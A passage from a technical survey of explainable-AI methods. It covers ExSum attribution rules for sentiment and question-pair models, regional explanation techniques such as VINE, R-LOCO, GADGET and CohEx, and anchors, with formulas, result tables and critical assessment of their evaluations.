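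Only 64% of stop words had values between -0.05 and 0.05, although they were expected to be the easy case because words like "the" and "of" express no opinion about a film. Covering 90% of them took a range of -0.07 to 0.12 on average. A strongly positive word can satisfy its own rule with a value as low as 0.01, so a stop word sometimes counts for more than a word of strong praise.

The range for stop words also skews positive. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what they call a grammaticality bias. SHAP hides some words and records how the prediction changes, and a sentence without its stop words is usually ungrammatical. If the model treats bad grammar as a sign of a negative review, restoring "the" repairs the sentence and raises the score, so SHAP gives "the" a positive value. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the attribution values alone do not separate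 the effect of grammar from other effects of the missing word. A direct test would give the model complete reviews with grammatical errors and check whether its predictions became more negative.

The same bias could help explain why 60% of all words have values of at least 0.01. If most words help keep a sentence grammatical, most would get a small positive value, and strongly positive words would be harder to distinguish from the rest.

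Words with no sentiment, which include most nouns and verbs, such as "movie" and "get", needed a wider range than stop words did. The range from -0.15 to 0.15 contains about 84% of all values in the corpus, so the rule is not very informative. It is in effect the union's catch-all rule, for a class of words that share only a neutral score. In the complaint "They felt like the same movie to me.", "same" has a value of -0.82, far outside the ranges for both zero-sentiment and weakly positive words.

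### Rules about rewritten reviews

Zhou applied the same scoring to another kind of explanation for the film reviews. Polyjuice, a language model trained to make specified changes to a sentence, rewrites a review, and the reader sees how the prediction changes. For these explanations, a rule predicts the probability of "positive" after the rewrite instead of an attribution value.

Two rules predicted the model's behaviour well. After Polyjuice replaced one proper noun with another, the prediction stayed within 0.05 of the original in 91.4% of cases, at a sharpness of 56.5%. After a short insertion, it did so in 89.1% of cases, at a sharpness of 57.3%. Both rules beat chance by more than 46 points.

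The third expectation was that negating a review would move the prediction to the other side of 0.5, but this happened in only 30.4% of cases. Much of this low validity came from the rewriting program, Polyjuice. Zhou read the rewritten sentences and found that many were poor negations. For instance, Polyjuice changed "Never engaging" to "Not engaging", which is still a criticism. In another review, it negated the description of the plot but left "the dumbest, sketchiest movie on record" unchanged. For reviews of at most six words, which are easier to negate correctly, the prediction changed sides in 56.2% of cases.

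### Eleven rules for question pairs

Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the rules for question pairs in two versions, one for each prediction. A positive attribution value here means the word moved the model towards "equivalent".

| Rule | Prediction | Predicted range | Coverage (%) | Validity (%) | Sharpness (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | different | partner's value ± 0.07 | 11.7 | 90.9 | 39.5 | 30.4 |
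| Matching words | equivalent | partner's value ± 0.18 | 12.4 | 90.3 | 38.6 | 28.9 |
| Non-matching words | different | -0.35 to 0.01 | 18.7 | 90.0 | 35.5 | 25.5 |
| Question marks | different | -0.04 to 0.03 | 5.2 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 26.7 |
| Question marks | equivalent | -0.07 to 0.06 | 3.8 | 90.0 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| Stop words | different | -0.07 to 0.03 on average | 22.3 | 90.0 | 32.8 | 22.8 |
| Stop words | equivalent | -0.09 to 0.1 on average | 12.6 | 90.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
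| Negation words | different | -0.21 to 0.01 | 0.3 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Negation words | equivalent | -0.1 to 0.24 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| All other words | different | -0.09 to 0.05 on average | 4.0 | 92.1 | 23.5 | 15.6 |
| All other words | equivalent | -0.13 to 0.25 | 8.8 | 90.3 | 5.7 | -4.0 |
| Union, construction set | | | 100 | 90.3 | 29.3 | 19.6 |
| Union, evaluation set | | | 100 | 90.0 | 29.1 | 19.1 |

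The overall gain is a little higher than for the film reviews and spread more evenly across the rules, at least when the model predicts that the questions differ.

Zhou and colleagues expected the two words in a matching pair, such as "travel" in both questions about travelling alone, to have similar values. This is plausible given how LIME works. Deleting either "travel" leaves the other without a counterpart, so the two deletions should affect the prediction in much the same way. Deleting both removes the mismatch, but LIME's equation has one coefficient per word and no term for the pair, so it cannot represent that effect separately.

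The expectation held in both groups, but with different precision. A margin of 0.07 on either side of the partner's value was enough for about 90% validity when the model predicted "different", but the margin had to be 0.18 when it predicted "equivalent". The two rules still have almost the same sharpness. A window more than twice as wide can exclude as many values only if it lies where values are sparser, usually further from zero. Zhou and colleagues infer that matching words make a much larger and less predictable contribution when the model predicts "equivalent".

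For pairs predicted to be different, about 90% of the words without a match in the other question have values between -0.35 and 0.01. Nearly all of that range is negative, so these words mostly push the prediction towards "different", as they should in a sensible model. In one pair, both questions ask for good baby girl names, but one says "starting with D" and the other says "starting with D or H". Only the "H" changes the content, so a model that ignored such a word could not tell the two questions apart.

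The authors discarded the corresponding rule for pairs predicted to be equivalent, which left many of its words to the catch-all rule for that prediction. That rule holds 8.8% of the weight, compared with 4.0% for its counterpart, and is the only rule in either union that does worse than chance. Its range contains 94.3% of all attribution values in the dataset but only 90.3% of the values it is supposed to describe, because the words it covers have extreme values more often than other words do.

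Question marks end almost every question and carry no information about its meaning. Their values are small, but the range for "equivalent" is almost twice as wide as for "different". Stop words show the same contrast. Negation words have mostly negative values when the model predicts "different", as they did in the film reviews, but not when it predicts "equivalent". Both negation rules are based on very little text.

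### The contrast between the two predictions

Wherever both predictions have a rule, the range for "equivalent" is wider. Weighted by coverage, the rules for pairs predicted to be equivalent also gain less, about 11 points on average compared with about 25 for pairs predicted to be different. Most of those 11 points come from matching words. For all other words in these pairs, the average gain is only about two points, so the union gives almost no information about them.

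Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model predicts "different" by default. Many "different" pairs consist of unrelated questions, which stay unrelated when a word is deleted, so the prediction hardly changes and LIME's coefficients stay small and stable. The model predicts "equivalent" only when all parts of both questions fit together, so the importance of any one word depends on sentence structure, which the rules do not capture.

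The narrow ranges for question marks and stop words agree with this account. The range for non-matching words agrees less well, since values as low as -0.35 show that some predictions of "different" do depend on single words. These low values may come from pairs like the one about baby names, where the two questions are almost identical. Zhou and colleagues offer the default as one possible explanation but did not test it. A simple check would be to divide the pairs predicted to be different into unrelated and nearly identical ones. If the explanation is right, the attribution values should vary much less in the unrelated pairs.

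### A separate range for every word

For the question pairs, the automatic alternative was the list of more than 2,000 single-word rules that Zhou and colleagues call the **word-average baseline**. They centred each range on the word's average attribution and set the width so that the overall sharpness matched that of the hand-written union.

On the construction set, the baseline did slightly better than the hand-written union, gaining 20.2 points against 19.6. On the evaluation set, its gain fell to 13.8 points, and only on words it had seen before, while the hand-written union gained 19.1 points with full coverage.

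Zhou and colleagues expected the baseline to do badly, because a word's role in this task depends on the other question. For example, "travel" may push the prediction towards "equivalent" when the other question also contains it and towards "different" when it does not, so an average over both cases describes neither well.

However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of human judgement, because the hand-written rules use the model's prediction and, for matching words, the partner's attribution value, while the baseline uses only the word. A program that kept two averages for each word, one for each prediction, would be a fairer baseline. It might capture much of the difference in spread between the two groups, but it would still not apply to new words.

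### Applying the rules to larger models

These studies are hard to repeat on a large language model, mainly because it writes text instead of choosing between two classes. Sarpong and Commey list the choices a researcher must make before computing attribution values for such a model. The "prediction" could be the score of a single token (a word or part of a word), the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The "feature" could be a token, a sentence, or an entire document that the model has retrieved. Each set of choices changes what is being explained, so rules written for one would not carry over to another. Explainers also require a lot of computation because they run the model many times for each input.

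Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of the Shapley value assume a model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas large language models usually sample their output. If attribution values change between runs, a unit may satisfy a rule in one run and break it in the next. Validity would then have to be averaged over runs as well as units.

Despite these problems, researchers have computed attribution values for larger models. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends LIME and SHAP to models that summarise texts or answer questions about them. To save computation, the method can score whole sentences first and then divide only a few of them into phrases or words. An earlier version of the paper (2024) includes a summarisation model with 20 billion parameters, more than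 a hundred times as many as RoBERTa's base version. Writing ExSum rules for such values would require conditions that work for sentences as well as words, and a new way of weighting units of such different sizes.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025), the closest later work on rules for large language models, uses SHAP values to guide a search for rules about what triggers certain behaviour in a model. Those rules use properties of the topic to predict the model's output rather than the attribution value of a word, so they neither confirm nor contradict the results for film reviews and question pairs.

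## Finding the conditions automatically

Zhou and colleagues found the classes for their rules by reading explanations and guessing what the words had in common. A program can take over part of this work by looking for cases that the model treats alike and for a condition that picks them out. Most such programs work on tables, where the columns already serve as descriptors. (CFIRE and CEGA also start from attribution values, but their rules predict the model's class.)

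### Clusters of effect curves

In *VINE*, Britton (2019) proposed a category of regional explanations, which lie between local and global ones. To qualify, a method must either use an algorithm to identify and succinctly describe a region where the model treats many data points alike, or describe the behaviour that these points share. An if-then rule needs both descriptions, the region for its "if" and the behaviour for its "then". Britton's method, also called VINE, provides both.

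VINE starts from individual effect curves. In the bicycle-hire data, each hour has its own temperature curve, which a program draws by varying the temperature, keeping everything else about that hour unchanged, and recording the model's predictions. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve, a common summary of a feature's effect, but opposite effects can cancel out in it.

VINE looks for groups of similar curves in three steps, which it repeats for every feature:

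1. It clusters the curves by slope, so that a busy hour and a quiet hour with the same response to temperature can fall into one group.
2. For each group, it fits a decision tree with a single split that separates the group's members from all other cases. This split, such as "working day = no", becomes the group's condition.
3. It merges groups whose conditions use the same feature and direction and have nearly equal thresholds (within 5% of a feature's range).

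For the hour of the day, VINE found a separate group with the condition "working day = no", the same division that Gkolemis and colleagues found. It also found that in the late afternoon and evening, hires rise sharply at a perceived temperature of about 24 °C. In the morning and early afternoon, hires stay mostly flat until it is very hot.

Britton tested how much of the model's behaviour someone could reconstruct from the curves. For each case *x*, a program looks up the curve that applies to each feature, reads off the change from the average prediction, and adds up the changes:

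$$\hat f(x) = \bar f + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Here *f̄* is the average prediction and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the curve for feature *j*. If a case meets several conditions, the program averages their curves, and if it meets none, the program uses the partial dependence curve. The score is *r*², which measures how closely the reconstructed predictions follow the model's own. VINE's curves scored higher than partial dependence curves on all three datasets (diabetes severity, Boston house prices and bicycle hire), and higher than the individual curves on two of them.

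A group's average curve did better than a case's own curve, which seems odd. Britton suspects that averaging smooths out instabilities in the individual curves. Double counting probably also contributes. If a model predicts *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the individual curves for both features contain the whole product, so adding them counts it twice. The result is good evidence that VINE improves on a single average curve, but weaker evidence that its groups are the right ones. Britton also used the same data to train the models, find the groups and score them.

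Another check was whether VINE's conditions used features that interact strongly with the feature under study. Between 60.5% and 65.7% of the conditions used one of the top three, according to a standard measure of interaction. Random choice would have given 23.1% to 30%.

A single split cannot express a condition such as "working day and before nine in the morning". Effect curves can also include impossible inputs, because the program changes one feature and keeps the others fixed. For example, an early version of VINE reported unusually low predictions for spring days between July and December. This describes the model, but no real day meets the condition.

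### Clusters of attribution values

Attribution values offer another way to group cases. Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied it to a benchmark dataset on wear in aircraft engines. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the SHAP values of every case, which gives each case a list of numbers, one per feature.
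2. Compress the lists to a few dimensions with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar cases close together.
3. Find dense groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering program that works out the number of groups itself and leaves isolated cases out.
4. Search for rules that separate each group from the rest, using a program called SkopeRules.

Cohen and colleagues limit the rules in three ways. A rule may use only the ten features with the highest average absolute SHAP values, it may have at most two terms, and it must refer to the original feature values. The last restriction keeps the conditions independent of the attribution values, as ExSum also requires.

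For 12 of the 16 groups, these short rules reached a precision above 0.85, meaning that more than 85% of the cases meeting the rule belonged to the group. The other four groups had no rule this short and precise. Precision doesn't measure how much of a group a rule covers, so a rule that matches only a tenth of the members and no other cases has perfect precision.

Precision in this sense differs from validity. Suppose a rule has a precision of 85%, and 90% of the group's values for some feature lie in a certain range. If the members the rule covers are typical of the group, 76.5% of the covered cases are members with values in the range. The other 15% of covered cases are non-members, whose values may or may not fall in the range, so the rule's validity for that range is between 76.5% and 91.5%. Finding the exact figure requires a direct test.

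UMAP also involves chance, so the groups change somewhat between runs. Cohen and colleagues measured this by applying the same two clustering tools, without SHAP values, to 59,077 images from semiconductor manufacturing. The groupings from different runs had a similarity above 0.90, where 1 means identical, and the share of cases left out varied from 2% to 7%. A rule for a small group could still appear in one run and be missing from the next.

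Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, question whether SHAP values are suitable for finding regions at all. They use a function that switches between two formulas:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2, & x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4, & x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

Each feature is independent and uniform between -1 and 1. When *x*<sub>6</sub> is negative, the output does not depend on *x*<sub>3</sub>, yet *x*<sub>3</sub> still gets a SHAP value. SHAP averages over every order of revealing the features, and in half of the orders *x*<sub>3</sub> comes before *x*<sub>6</sub>. At that point the second formula still has a probability of one half, so revealing *x*<sub>3</sub> changes the expected output by *x*<sub>3</sub>/2. In the other half of the orders it changes nothing, which gives

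$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{x_3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{x_3}{4}.$$

The same calculation gives *x*<sub>1</sub> a value of 3*x*<sub>1</sub>/4. A rule that predicted a SHAP value of zero for *x*<sub>3</sub> whenever *x*<sub>6</sub> is negative would almost always be wrong, although it describes the formula correctly. The rule would have to predict a range from -0.25 to 0.25 instead.

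Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, measures the importance of feature *j* by training one model on all the features and another without *j*, then recording how much worse the prediction for each case becomes. It clusters the cases by these losses and gives every case its cluster's average as its explanation. A new case joins the cluster nearest to it in feature values. The table gives the percentage of truly active features that each method ranked in the top places on three artificial functions. Each function switches between formulas whose parts are linear, curved or products of two features.

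| Method | Linear | Curved | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, clustering by feature values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| One importance score for the whole dataset | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |

The first three rows show that cluster quality matters a great deal, and that clustering cases by how the features affect them helps. For the linear function, a decision tree trained to describe R-LOCO's clusters split first on the sign of *x*<sub>6</sub>, which is the correct condition. A tree for the clusters of feature values split first on an irrelevant feature.

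The SHAP scores call for more caution. If SHAP values for the linear function are 3*x*/4 for active features and *x*/4 for inactive ones, then with *x*<sub>6</sub> excluded from the ranking, the top two places should contain about 80% of the active features. The published 41% is hard to reconcile with this, so approximation error or some detail of the set-up may account for much of the gap. The test also defines importance as R-LOCO does, counting a feature as important only if the formula for that region uses it.

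R-LOCO can fail to separate regions where a feature has opposite effects. If the output is *x*<sub>2</sub> when *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and -*x*<sub>2</sub> when *x*<sub>1</sub> is negative, leaving out *x*<sub>2</sub> causes the same loss in both regions, so the clustering cannot separate them. Amoukou and Brunel point out that adding the signed change in the prediction solves this problem. ExSum rules usually predict a sign, so a search for their conditions would need to include the signed change.

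### Splitting the data step by step

Clustering methods find the groups first and then look for a description, which may fit badly. Recursive splitting avoids this because each region is a condition from the start. GADGET, the method behind *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, works in this way. It measures how much the effect curves in a region *A* differ from their average:

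$$R(A) = \sum_j \sum_v \sum_{x \in A} \big(h_j(v, x) - \bar h_{j,A}(v)\big)^2.$$

Here *h<sub>j</sub>*(*v*, *x*) is the height of case *x*'s curve for feature *j* at the value *v*, after shifting the curve so that its average is zero. The second term is the average height of all the curves in the region. GADGET tries many ways of dividing *A* into two parts and keeps the one with the lowest total, *R*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + *R*(*A*<sub>2</sub>). It then splits each part in the same way until further splits no longer reduce the total enough.

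This example uses four days with invented numbers to show how a split is made. The last two columns give the height of each day's temperature curve at 10 °C and 25 °C.

| Day | Working day | Humid | 10 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | -20 | 20 |
| 2 | yes | no | -30 | 30 |
| 3 | no | yes | -90 | 90 |
| 4 | no | no | -100 | 100 |

At 25 °C the average height is 60, and the squared differences from it are 1,600, 900, 900 and 1,600, which add up to 5,000. The values at 10 °C add another 5,000, so the total before any split is 10,000. Splitting by working day gives group averages of 25 and 95 at 25 °C. Each height is then only 5 away from its group's average, and the total over both temperatures falls to 200. Splitting by humidity groups days 1 and 3, with an average of 55, and days 2 and 4, with an average of 65. Each height is still 35 away from its group's average, and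 the total is 9,800.

GADGET would therefore split by working day. Warming from 10 °C to 25 °C adds an average of 50 hires on working days and 190 on other days. The overall average of 120 is not close to the true effect on any of the four days.

In the real data, Herbinger and colleagues found that their model's temperature effect depends on both the hour and whether it is a working day. The effect is strongest at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and weaker in the morning and at night. Splitting by working day still leaves a gradual change from hour to hour, which would take many more splits to capture. Their method, GRANITE, can instead keep joint effects of two features and split only to remove more complicated ones. It then needs only one split, by working day, and shows the joint effect of hour and temperature in each region. This makes the conditions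 simpler, but the reader has to understand a surface instead of a curve.

GRANITE generalises GADGET's criterion. It compares two measures of a feature's effect, one that includes all its interactions with other features and one that includes none:

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega_k}\Big[\sum_i \big(\phi_i^{\text{full}}(x) - \phi_i^{\text{pure}}(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the Ω<sub>*k*</sub> are the regions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the difference between the two measures consists entirely of interactions. If the sum reaches zero, every case in a region follows the region's average curve exactly, so a rule could predict a single value without error.

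Herbinger and colleagues measured the fall in disagreement on test data not used to choose the splits. With two, up to four and up to eight regions, 26%, 10% and 3% of the disagreement remained for a neural network, and 30%, 11% and 4% for a random forest. These results were nearly the same as for their first model, which makes it unlikely that the regions fit quirks of one sample or one type of model.

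A search that chooses one split at a time can miss conditions that work only in pairs. Suppose warmth raises hires on dry working days and on wet days off, and has no effect otherwise. Splitting the data by working day alone, or by rain alone, leaves both kinds of curve in each part. Neither split reduces the spread, so the search may stop before it finds the four regions that would remove it.

### Recalculating the values inside each group

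SHAP compares each case with a background dataset, usually drawn from all the data. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, argue that this lets the model's behaviour elsewhere leak into the explanation of a group. Two models can agree on every member of a group and still give it different SHAP values because they differ outside it. CohEx therefore recalculates the values each time the groups change:

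1. Pick *k* cases at random as centres and assign every other case to the nearest one.
2. Recalculate the attribution values in each group, using only its members as background.
3. Add or remove centres so that the values within each group become more alike.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop improving, then start again from other random centres and keep the best result.

The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between a case's attribution values and the average of its group, plus a penalty for using too many groups. On the bicycle data, with SHAP values and four groups, Meng and colleagues obtained these results:

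| Method | Spread within groups | Leakage | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |
| CohEx without recalculation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID, a forerunner of GADGET | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |

Leakage was measured by randomising the model's outputs outside a group and recording how much the group's explanation changed. Agreement between two runs is 100% when they produce identical groups and about zero when their groups match no more than chance would predict.

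CohEx clearly reduces leakage. Its low spread doesn't necessarily mean that its groups are better, because recalculation changes the SHAP values. These values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction in the background data. This difference is usually smaller when the background consists of similar cases, and smaller values tend to have smaller squared distances.

The low agreement between runs is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to write rules, because two analysts could run CohEx on the same model and data and get quite different groups. REPID, which splits the data step by step, found the same groups every time. CohEx also gives no readable condition for its groups, since membership depends on which centre is nearest. Meng and colleagues suggest limiting the groups to those that a rule can describe, but leave this for later work.

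SHAP values recalculated within a group can also differ from those calculated on the full dataset. In a group that contains only working days, the feature "working day" is the same for every case in the background, so its SHAP value is zero. With the full dataset as background, it may have a large value for the same cases. An ExSum rule predicts the values that the explainer gives with one fixed background, so a range based on recalculated values could be wrong for almost every case.

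### A few local models for the whole dataset

LIME's linear equation for one case often works for other cases too. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use this overlap to replace hundreds of local explanations with a handful. Each explanation *g<sub>i</sub>* has to be a small model that can make predictions. A program applies every explanation to every case and checks whether its error *ℓ*, compared with the model's own prediction *ŷ*, stays within a tolerance *ε*. The coverage of a set *S* of explanations is the share of cases for which at least one of them is good enough:

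$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\big(g_i(x_j),\, \hat y_j\big) \le \varepsilon\,\big\}\Big|.$$

ExplainReduce builds the set with the same greedy method as submodular pick, and with the same guarantee, but it counts the cases that the chosen explanations describe correctly instead of the features that a reader gets to see. Other versions reduce the average error or balance it against coverage.

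Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets with several explainers. In the results they highlight, five explanations predicted the model's output on new data about as well as a full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little improvement. In an artificial dataset with four clusters, each following its own linear equation, the method recovered equations close to the true ones and assigned most data points to the right equation.

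Coverage alone is a generous score because a case counts as covered if any of the equations fits it. Suppose five unrelated equations each come within the tolerance for a random 30% of cases. Together they would cover 1 - 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%, without describing any real region. Picking the equation after seeing the model's output has the same flaw as an applicability condition that depends on the attribution value. The results on new data avoid this problem because each case gets the equation of the nearest training case, whether or not it fits.

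That assignment does not tell a reader when each equation applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores where the cases lie in the data, so the cases that share an equation may be scattered. For a dataset on personal income, a single linear equation for everyone was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the cases, but it predicted new cases better than the full set of local explanations did, so it makes sense to try one equation before looking for regions.

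### Rules for signals inside a language model

Friedman and colleagues read their rules for GPT-2 small from the model's weights instead of searching through observed values. Their signals come from attention heads, the parts of the model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Each pair of words has an attention score, which measures how strongly the current word draws information from the earlier one, and a value score, which measures whether that information raises or lowers the signal. If both scores are positive, the pair becomes a rule for when the signal is active. For example, one signal is active when "If" comes earlier in the text and the current word is "then".

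A high attention score with a negative value score gives an absence rule. For example, one signal becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. That word both draws attention away from "://" and lowers the signal directly.

Friedman and colleagues tested how well the rules predicted whether a signal was active. They sampled 100 signals from each attention head. For each signal, they took the 100 texts in which it was strongest and 100 random texts in which it was zero, and used half of them for evaluation. Rules based on simple word pairs did fairly well, except in the later layers.

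The evidence for absence rules is stronger because it comes from an intervention. Friedman and colleagues took texts that met a rule in the first layer and put one to four copies of a suppressing word in front of them. The signal weakened with each copy. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that contain a word pair also contain its suppressing word, so a rule without the exception would be wrong fairly often. The share of signals with such exceptions is less clear, since the paper gives it as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places.

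Rules that depend on counting were harder to find. Friedman and colleagues report only a few examples, such as a signal that is stronger when "games" occurs several times. Their rules also treat each word as having a single relevant property, so they cannot yet express how a pair such as "If" and "then" may lose its effect when the words are far apart.

The test was also easier than real use, because it used equal numbers of the strongest cases and cases where the signal was zero. Suppose a rule recognises 90% of active cases and wrongly labels 10% of inactive ones as active. In a balanced test, 90% of its positive predictions are correct. If the signal is active at only 1% of the words in ordinary text, about 8% are correct.

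### Turning regions into rules with ranges

Most of these methods state what a group does on average, without a range that a value can fall inside or outside:

| Method | Condition | Predicted behaviour | Score | Range or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | one split on one feature | effect curve | accuracy of the condition, *r*² of the rebuilt predictions | average |
| SHAP clusters with SkopeRules | up to two terms | membership of a group with similar SHAP values | precision and recall | neither |
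| R-LOCO | nearest cluster, or a decision tree fitted to the clusters | loss from leaving out each feature | variance within clusters | average |
| GADGET | series of splits | effect curves or SHAP values | remaining spread | average |
| GRANITE | series of splits | effect or importance of each feature | remaining disagreement | average |
| CohEx | nearest centre | attribution values | squared distance from the average | average |
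| ExplainReduce | nearest training case | the model's output | coverage within a tolerance, average error | range |
| Rules for attention signals | word pairs | signal active or inactive | precision and recall | range (above zero, or zero) |

An average can be useless for predicting single cases. If half of a group's values are -0.5 and half are 0.5, the average is zero and no case is near it. The spread within the group shows how far cases tend to be from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 90% of any set of values lie within √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations of their average. On the linear function, the average variance within a cluster was 0.002 for R-LOCO and 0.012 when it clustered cases by their feature values. If these are treated as the variance of a single feature's scores, a range with a guaranteed validity of 90% extends 0.14 on either side of the average with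 the first variance and 0.35 with the second. Because the guarantee holds for any distribution, a much narrower range is usually enough.

An author would take the conditions from one of these programs, set a range from the values in the construction set, and measure validity and sharpness on the evaluation set. Separate data matter even more here than for hand-written rules, because a program can compare many splits and some will look good by chance. With the ten features and up to 40 thresholds per feature that Herbinger and colleagues allowed, it can compare up to 400 first splits.

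A low spread does not ensure a sharp rule, because values near zero are common. GADGET would not split a group of values near zero, but it would keep trying to split a group with values near -0.9 and 0.9, even though two narrow intervals would describe that group precisely. A search for ExSum rules would work better if it compared the values in a group with those in the whole dataset, as sharpness does.

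The same kind of search could work on the film reviews if each word became a row in a table, with its descriptors as columns and its attribution value as the number to predict. A program that splits the table could find both a class such as "adjectives with a sentiment score below some threshold" and the threshold itself. It could not find the rule for matching words in the question pairs unless someone first added a column with the attribution value of each word's match.

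## Comparison with anchors, rule lists and decision sets

Anchors, rule lists and decision sets use if-then rules to predict a model's output directly, without using attribution values. For example, if a review meets some condition, the model will call it positive. Zhou and colleagues argue in *ExSum* that attribution rules can capture a wider variety of behaviours than rules about the output. Judging that claim requires examining what the other forms predict and how well people can use them.

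### Anchors

An **anchor** is a condition on an input under which the model's prediction stays the same with high probability. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed the idea to fix a weakness of LIME, their earlier method. For one sentiment model, LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad." suggests that "not" pushes the prediction towards "positive". A reader who expects "not" to have the same effect in a review that contains "not good" will be wrong, and the explanation does not show where it stops applying. The anchor for the first review is the presence of both "not" and "bad", and it predicts "positive". If either word is missing, the anchor does not apply.

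Formally, a condition *A* is an anchor for the input *x* if *x* itself satisfies it and

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(z) = f(x)\}\big] \ge \tau.$$

Here *f* gives the predicted class, and *D* is the **perturbation distribution**, which generates altered copies *z* of the input. *D*(*z* | *A*) includes only copies that satisfy the condition. The left-hand side is the anchor's **precision**, the share of these copies that keep the original prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold *τ* at 0.95. Among the conditions that pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it:

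$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[A(z)\big].$$

The method for making copies depends on the type of data. For text, a program keeps the words in the condition and replaces others at random with words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. For a table, it keeps the columns in the condition and takes the rest of the row from real data. For an image, it keeps some patches and covers the rest with another picture.

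The 95% therefore refers to altered copies, and real reviews may differ from them. Every copy of "This movie is not bad." has the same length as the original, so the test gives little evidence about a long review with "not" in its first sentence and "bad" in its last. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, criticise anchors for measuring precision on artificial samples instead of the data's own distribution. They also point out that precision is an average over the whole region. An anchor can therefore have high precision and still be wrong for every copy that contains some other word, provided that word is rare.

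Their alternative, the sufficient rule, requires the prediction to be stable with high probability at every point of the region. It also works for models that predict a number, where the prediction has to stay within a fixed distance of the original one. The "then" part of the rule is then a range, as in ExSum, but of outputs.

The definitions also limit how broad an anchor can be. Copies that satisfy the anchor and keep the prediction make up cov(*A*) times the precision, and they cannot outnumber the copies that keep the prediction at all. If *p* is the share of all copies with the original class, it follows that

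$$\mathrm{cov}(A) \le \frac{p}{\tau}.$$

If only 2% of the copies keep the original class, an anchor with a precision threshold of 0.95 can cover at most about 2.1% of all the copies. Anchors for predictions of rare classes are therefore narrow, however simple the model is.

### The search for an anchor

The number of possible conditions doubles with every word in the input, so the search builds one up from nothing:

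1. Start with the empty condition, which every copy satisfies.
2. Make a list of candidates, each adding one feature of the input to the current condition.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered copies.
4. Keep the best candidate and stop if it passes the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Each added feature narrows the condition, so coverage falls while precision usually rises. The search always ends, because a condition that fixes the whole input is a valid, though useless, anchor.

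The third step takes most of the computation. Making a fixed number of copies per candidate would waste model runs on clearly poor candidates and leave too few for those that are nearly tied. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull means making one copy that satisfies the candidate and checking whether the model's prediction stays the same.

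The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for every candidate's precision. At each step it samples one copy for the current leader and one for the rival whose interval reaches highest. It stops when the rival's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the leader's lower limit, a tolerance set by Ribeiro and colleagues. With at least 95% probability, the chosen candidate's true precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's. The program takes further samples to decide whether the chosen candidate passes the 0.95 threshold.

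A search that keeps only one candidate can miss phrases such as "not bad", where neither word may have much effect alone. The full method therefore uses beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at every stage, and returns the passing condition with the highest coverage. "This movie is not bad." has five words and a full stop, so all six single-item conditions fit in the beam and the search can examine every pair.

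In the 2018 experiments, an anchor took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing anchors and transforming them for reuse. This makes large collections of anchors more practical, but each anchor must still be checked separately.

### What people could predict with anchors

In the doctoral thesis *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro (2018) compares anchors with LIME on tabular data about income, reoffending and loans, using three models for each. Simulated users applied one explanation to new cases. Anchors gave the right prediction in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases they covered, while LIME's equation, applied to every case, was right in 65.7% to 81.0%. The average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test cases, but several well-chosen anchors together covered much more. On the reoffending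 data, a random anchor for one model covered 4.8%, and ten chosen by submodular pick covered about half.

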